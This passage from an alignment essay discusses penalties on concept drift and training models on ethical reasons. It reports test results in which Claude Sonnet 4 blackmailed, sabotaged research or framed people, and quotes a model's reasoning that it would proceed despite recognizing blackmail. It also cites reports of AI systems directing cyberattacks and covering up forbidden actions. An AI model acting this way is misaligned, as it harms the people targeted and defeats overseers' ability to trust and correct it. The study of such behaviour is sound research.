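Like a KL penalty, the budget doesn't constrain geometry directly, but that may not matter if a concept's meaning is its inferential role. A developer could measure drift on questions such as whether Anna was honest about the brakes and what her buyer may conclude from her honesty or dishonesty. That would protect the inferences, which the angles capture only roughly. It would also hold the model's commitments in place along with its concepts, because an answer can reflect both.

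### What freezing would prevent

The case for freezing relations is strongest when training has nothing to do with values. A developer teaching a model algebra has no reason to want its concept of honesty to change. Any change would be accidental, and more likely to spoil a good concept than to improve it. Monitoring is also easier if concepts stay in place, because old probes keep working.

A penalty on changing the relations between concepts preserves whatever the model started with, including its mistakes. Suppose a model has learned from old legal texts to treat marriage as permanent consent. To correct this, training has to separate consent from marriage, and the penalty would resist that change. Morelli and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. The original CLIP was very poor at recognising animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. At camera sites it hadn't trained on,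 it scored 34.7 after fine-tuning with a penalty on all movement, slightly below the 35.6 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning. The selective penalty, which allowed the model to reweight its features, raised the score to 38.1.

New facts cause a similar difficulty. A model that learns that lobsters probably feel pain should change its judgments about some ways of cooking them. On Brandom's view, "cruel" can keep its meaning through this change, but the model's direction for "cruel" may well move closer to its direction for boiling a live animal. A penalty would apply to this movement whether it came from learning or from damage.

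Protecting only the relations among values, such as cruelty's opposition to kindness, might not keep the values stable. Their links to other concepts, such as the link between killing and wrongness, tie value words to what they apply to. If training could change all of those links, the values could apply to different things even though their arrangement stayed the same.

A developer therefore has to choose which relations to protect. She might hold "torturing someone for fun is cruel" fixed and leave open whether cruelty applies to lobsters. She could apply the penalty while training the model in algebra or programming, and lift it when she means to change the model's values. Afterwards she could check the new relations and use them as the reference for later training. This would let the concepts develop, but someone would have to judge which changes are improvements, because that can't be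 determined from the geometry.

Even a penalty that kept the relations perfectly fixed would not protect a model's commitments. The Qwen model helped with more harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful, so it had kept the distinction that such a penalty would have preserved.

### Adding reasons instead of restraints

Another approach is to give a model more and better material about its values. Grindrod and colleagues found that often-used words resist change in their models of word meaning, so a value concept with many well-supported uses might also be harder to change.

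*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested training of this kind at Anthropic, though to improve behaviour rather than to stabilise concepts. The researchers used fictional tests in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

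They then matched that result with a twenty-eighth of the data, using very different conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant never had to resist temptation itself. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, so the subject of the conversations mattered much less than the quality of the advice.

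The model trained on advice also behaved better overall on a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like the test. Training on such dilemmas can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the benefits would survive long training on mathematics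 or code.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. What a model learns from an example of good conduct seems to depend on how it already interprets the example.

The advice training may mostly change a model's commitments, rather than enrich its value concepts by connecting them to more reasons and cases. In an excerpt that Kutasov and colleagues publish from before the training, the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but goes ahead because its mission matters more. In an excerpt from afterwards, it calls the same plan manipulative and rejects it. The model could already apply the concept of blackmail to its own conduct, and the training seems to have added the step from recognizing blackmail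 to refusing to do it.

The model's idea of its own character also seems to matter. On the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The name should have made little difference if the problem had been a poor concept of sabotage. The stories about admirable AIs may work by changing what the model expects an AI to do, without changing its concept of sabotage.

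Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently haven't been enough.

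The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar cases, while Lindsey describes how often it fails to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly, and they warn that their tests cover only a limited set of situations.

Neither source shows whether good generalisation depends on the relations among value concepts. Kutasov and colleagues measured models' behaviour and their recall of the constitution, but not the angles between honesty, care and harm. Lindsey's statement, from a post on research priorities, is also about behaviour. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on constitutional documents and another on the same amount of neutral text, then fine-tune both on mathematics. If the relations among value concepts changed less in the first copy, the constitutional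 documents would have stabilised them. If the relations changed equally in both copies but the first still behaved better, the benefit would come from its commitments.
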